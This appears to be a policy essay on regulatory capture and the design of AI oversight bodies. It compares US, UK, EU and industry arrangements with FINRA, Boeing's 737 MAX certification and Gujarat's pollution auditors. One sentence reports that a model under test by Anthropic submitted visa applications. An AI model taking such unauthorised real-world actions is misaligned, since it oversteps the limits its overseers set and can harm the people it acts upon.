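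|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | The Commerce Department | Congress, about $10 million a year | Government staff, as voluntary guidance | No | Yes, but it has stopped | No | The best-paid can't lobby it for a year |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Taxpayers, roughly $80 million a year | Its own staff design the tests | No | Yes | No | Civil-service rules, for up to two years |
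| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The EU budget | EU legislators, with a Code drafted by outside experts | Yes | Yes, except trade secrets | Yes, through Commission fines | Staff must report new jobs for two years |
| White House accord | Each company hires its own auditor | Each company | Each company, within four agreed points | Only if the company agrees | – | No | – |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | The three founding companies | The companies | The authority | – | – | – | – |
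| California's SB 813 (early version) | Private certifiers, approved by the attorney general | Probably developers, through fees | The certifiers, with the attorney general's approval | Only for developers that volunteer | Yearly reports to the state | It could withdraw a certificate | Each certifier's own conflict rules |

The EU AI Office has the strongest formal powers of the six bodies. Since August 2026 the Commission, which the Office belongs to, has been able to demand documents from a developer, test its models and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. But the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, and commissioners could hold back a fine to protect a trade deal even if no developer had asked them to.

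British ministers have similar influence over the AI Security Institute, which has no legal powers of its own. In February 2025 they changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and announced that it would not work on bias. They could do this by press release because no statute defines what the institute studies.

Under an early version of SB 813, California's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify developers, and a certified developer could have used its certificate as a defence if sued for harm. Developers would have had a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Banks did this with credit-rating agencies before 2008, when they could choose whichever agency rated a security highest.

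Another California bill, AB 1405, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency that also takes complaints about them. In September, the Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) wrote in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that "California registered the inspectors last week", then asked what they were supposed to inspect against. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on outside auditors, so who chooses and pays them matters just as much there.

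### CAISSI: industry capture or political control?

CAISSI now stands for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name follows President Trump's announcement, reported by Fladgate, that official documents would call AI "super intelligence".

According to the Associated Press, the centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. If one thorough test of a frontier model cost $500,000 in staff time and computing, the whole budget would pay for 20 tests, with nothing left for writing standards. The head of its parent institute is also its acting director. In August, members of Congress started asking why it had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed.

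Two former officials also told the agency that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Some critics fear officials will now alter or bury the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being close to the President could bring it more attention and money.

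Developers' known actions don't fit the idea that the industry has captured the centre. If it had, we would expect developers to have kept the centre short of money, or to have silenced it when its findings hurt them. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In June a House committee approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A company may want a bigger federal tester for selfish reasons, such as avoiding many different state ones, but it would still be trying to strengthen the centre.

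The halt in publishing isn't obviously good for American developers either. In autumn 2025 the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones, and American developers would presumably like more reports of that kind.

Political control explains more, including why a director who had worked at Anthropic was reportedly removed. The President has also taken closer control of decisions about AI. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman, Ferguson (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

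A small budget could explain why the centre tests few models, but it wouldn't explain a failure to publish finished reports, because publishing them costs very little.

If Congress replaced the centre with a proper regulator, the President would still control it. Gadinis points out that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Amodei wants an agency with the power to block models, but the President could dismiss its head for blocking a model or for failing to block one.

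Political control can still serve the industry. A President who wants light rules might withhold a worrying test result for his own reasons, and the developer would benefit without having asked. The pattern of missing reports would help show whether industry influence or politics was responsible. If officials withheld findings about every American developer but released those about Chinese models, industry influence and national pride would both be plausible explanations. If they released damaging findings about Anthropic but withheld those about companies the President likes, that would suggest political motives. An internal message showing who ordered the halt would be stronger evidence than either pattern.

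### An accord with dates but no penalties

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes its four points as focused on independent audits and internal controls. The companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems, submit to outside evaluation, and have an independent board committee review progress.

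Nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". That is an argument about the government's capacity, which his administration could increase by spending more on CAISI.

On 3 December, members of the task force and the companies set dates for the companies' next steps, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will put internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" for its independent board committee to have met.

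The dates make the promises easier to check, because anyone will be able to see by February which companies have named an auditor. In September, nobody could have said when a company was late. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still calls the accord nonbinding, and a company that misses a date faces no fine.

Companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, so an auditor could start work with no standards to audit against. The companies also had only four weeks from the December meeting to hire an auditor. A company in a hurry will probably choose a firm it already does business with, as Anthropic did when it picked Accenture.

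The administration has sometimes treated its voluntary system as if it were law. In October, the task force took its first action, demanding that developers report incidents, after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported on 15 October that the task force had formally adopted its charter.

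A government that simply did what the companies wanted would have little reason to threaten them. But pressure that depends on the President's mood is a poor substitute for a rule. He could apply it to Anthropic and spare a developer he prefers, and neither company could cite a statute that prohibited this.

### A standards authority without the government

The idea for a private standards authority came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. The new body could be a public-private partnership or an industry body. That month the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that the industry and the administration might soon agree on something similar, and argued that its success would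 depend on how they designed it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing such a body before Amodei published his September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, AFP reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to a report by The Information cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies then decided to create their own body, which would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. They haven't said what the body could do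 to a company that broke its rules, or whether it would test models itself.

They have approached at least two former White House officials about running it: Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI until June, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran science policy under President Biden. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reported the names, again citing The Information. People involved in the plan reportedly also said that CAISSI may lack the skill and money to test the most advanced models.

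The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the launch date as the end of 2026 or early 2027. No launch was publicly known by early December, so the authority is still a plan. Most of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed sources in one publication's reports.

If the reports are right, the developers did not set out to escape the government, which counts against the claim that they designed a powerless body to avoid real oversight. But federal backing would also have been valuable to them. Brokers have to join FINRA to deal with the public. If Congress made a similar rule for AI, the three founders could help write standards that Meta, xAI and every newcomer had to follow, which is what Sacks and Ferguson fear.

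Rivals can ignore standards that lack federal backing, so the private version is a weak tool for keeping out competitors. It is better suited to weakening regulation, because it could deflect demands for a testing law, as the accord might.

### How FINRA has done

FINRA has much more outside supervision, stronger powers and a broader funding base than the AI authority modelled on it would have. The SEC approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions, and its board has more public members than industry members. It can demand a broker's records, fine firms and ban people from the business. It is funded by its members, but there are more than 3,000 of them. If they all paid the same, FINRA would lose about 0.03 per cent of its fees when one left, while the AI authority would lose a third of its fees if Google left.

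FINRA's results are mixed. In 2009 it reviewed its own handling of Allen Stanford, who had sold investors billions of dollars in fraudulent certificates of deposit. Between 2003 and 2005 it had received credible warnings from at least five sources and failed to stop him. It also missed the fraud of Bernard Madoff, who had held posts in its predecessor organisation. The SEC, a government agency, missed Madoff's fraud too, despite repeated and detailed complaints, which weakens the case for blaming self-regulation.

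FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, so outsiders can measure how well it works. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used these records and found that about 7 per cent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the advisers who were caught lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. No comparable group of American brokers works under a different regulator, so we can't tell whether a government agency would have removed more of the advisers who committed misconduct.

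The courts may also limit how closely the US government can copy FINRA. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the decision, because a private body probably can't use that much government power unsupervised. An AI authority without a government supervisor could set conditions for its own members, but it would have difficulty gaining legal power over anyone else.

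### Boeing employees working for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the design of the Boeing 737 MAX, but Boeing employees did much of the checking. The FAA has let manufacturers' staff do some of its work for decades, and from 2009 Boeing also chose and managed the employees who did it. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing early in the project, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

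These employees worked for the regulator while Boeing paid them and decided their promotions. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

More staff at the FAA might not have been enough. In a 2021 criminal settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for pilot training about what MCAS could do. The FAA had the legal power to demand this information and still didn't get it. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator hides what it knows from Congress, but here the company hid information from the regulator.

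It isn't clear that this was capture. Boeing and other manufacturers lobbied for more delegation, and Congress encouraged it in a law that Trump signed a few weeks before the first crash. But the FAA also had too few engineers to check everything itself, and Congress wanted to save money. The safety record under delegation had also been very good for years. Major American airlines and their regional partners went from 2009 to 2025 without a crash that killed more than one person.

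The Boeing case is more useful as a warning about the design. Under the accord, an AI company will be able to dismiss the internal teams that monitor its models at will, as Boeing could dismiss its delegates. Aviation also has advantages that AI lacks, including decades of agreed tests and a regulator that can ground an aircraft.

### Does a weak design prove capture?

Politics produces weak agencies even when no company has captured anyone. Critics often infer capture from the design, arguing that an accord without penalties must be the work of companies that don't want to pay them. The companies surely prefer such an accord, but their preference doesn't show that they caused it.

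The political scientist Terry Moe wrote in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective". He explained that a new agency usually needs the votes of people who didn't want it. These opponents ask for a small budget, a short mandate or a duty to go to court, and the agency's supporters agree because the alternative is no agency. Supporters also restrict the agency themselves, since their opponents may control it after the next election.

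Even if Moe is right, the industry may still be partly to blame for a weak agency. The agency's opponents often include the companies it would regulate, and they may have bargained for the very clause that cripples it, so one still has to find out who asked for that clause.

Each innocent explanation can be checked in a different way. The companies signed the accord on the day they met the President, so haste could explain why it had no penalties then, but not a lack of penalties a year later. A small budget should affect only the features that cost money. Forbidding an auditor from having other business with the company it audits costs almost nothing, so if the accord's auditors have no such rule, the budget isn't the reason. A political choice should be visible in what politicians said before the companies approached them.

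The best-documented change of this kind came in an executive order that Trump signed in early June. A draft that Politico published on 22 May would have given the government 90 days to review a powerful new model. The signed order allowed 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. A consultant, Craig McDonogh, told the publication that Trump had been due to sign the stricter version in late May but delayed after pushback from the industry, including Sacks.

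If a new model earned a developer an extra $500 million a month, releasing it 60 days sooner would be worth about $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed order, but that doesn't show they had asked for the shorter review.

The order of events, a stricter draft followed by objections and then a laxer text, fits capture that weakens rules. But only one consultant connects the objections to the change, and he doesn't say which developers objected, if any did. Trump, who wanted light rules anyway, may have needed little persuading. Only the White House's drafts and messages between 22 May and the signing could settle whether developers' objections caused the change.

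Investigators can use weaknesses in a body's design to decide where to look for capture. The June order deserves more suspicion than CAISSI's budget because somebody changed a specific number after the industry complained.

### Safeguards that someone has tested

The best evidence for any safeguard comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where state law required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories and published the results in 2013.

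Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). When the researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same chimneys, they found that 59 per cent did. For a random half of the factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors under this system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

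The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It does show that auditors can report very differently when their clients no longer choose and pay them. Under the accord, by contrast, each company hires its own auditor.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system for AI similar to Gujarat's. An independent clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators so that they wouldn't depend on the companies they assess. Congress could pay for it with a levy. If five developers each paid $20 million a year into a common fund, none of them could punish an evaluator by withholding a fee.

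The repeat measurements would be harder to copy. An engineer can check a chimney reading by taking another with a second probe, but AI evaluators don't yet agree on how to test agents, even on simple tasks. Sayash Kapoor, who studies these tests, told the Associated Press that a test which checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made while booking it. A second evaluator could still rerun a random sample of the first one's tests with the same access, which would at least catch careless or dishonest work.

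Gadinis prefers accountancy as a model. The profession's associations set up an international standards committee in 1973, which he describes as a club for its first 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. From 2001 its board members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto only over who sits on the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

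That shows governments accept the standards, not that the standards are good. The board's independence from firms also didn't protect it from politicians. In October 2008, during the banking crisis, European governments threatened to override one of its rules. The board changed the rule within days, without its normal consultation, which let banks avoid reporting some of their losses. If the pressure on American AI oversight comes mainly from the White House, a board like this one would need protection from governments as much as from companies.

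The accountants reformed their organization because a regulator had something they wanted, which suggests a way to bring about similar changes in the planned AI authority. No American authority currently has that leverage over it, but Congress or the states could create it by making recognition valuable, for example by accepting the AI authority's audits as evidence that a developer has complied with the law.

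Requiring oversight bodies to publish their findings costs little money, but the evidence that it improves safety is weaker than one might expect. A well-known study attributed a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning in Los Angeles to the hygiene grades that restaurants had to display from 1998. Researchers led by Daniel Ho later found that a salmonella outbreak before the grades began probably explained the fall. Publication would still help people detect capture, because they can't compare how an overseer treats two developers without seeing its reports.

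Having more than one overseer also helps. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft within a day and the EU followed a day later, while the FAA waited until the third day. European regulators later did their own review before letting it fly again. A developer that had won over CAISI would still have to deal with the EU AI Office, which can demand access on its own authority, and with officials in California and New York. Federal preemption of state laws would remove some of that protection, even if nobody intended it to.

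After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress gave the FAA the power to approve the Boeing employees who do work on the FAA's behalf, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing them in alternating weeks. If Boeing's employees start passing aircraft that FAA inspectors would have failed, the records from Boeing's weeks should differ from those from the FAA's weeks.
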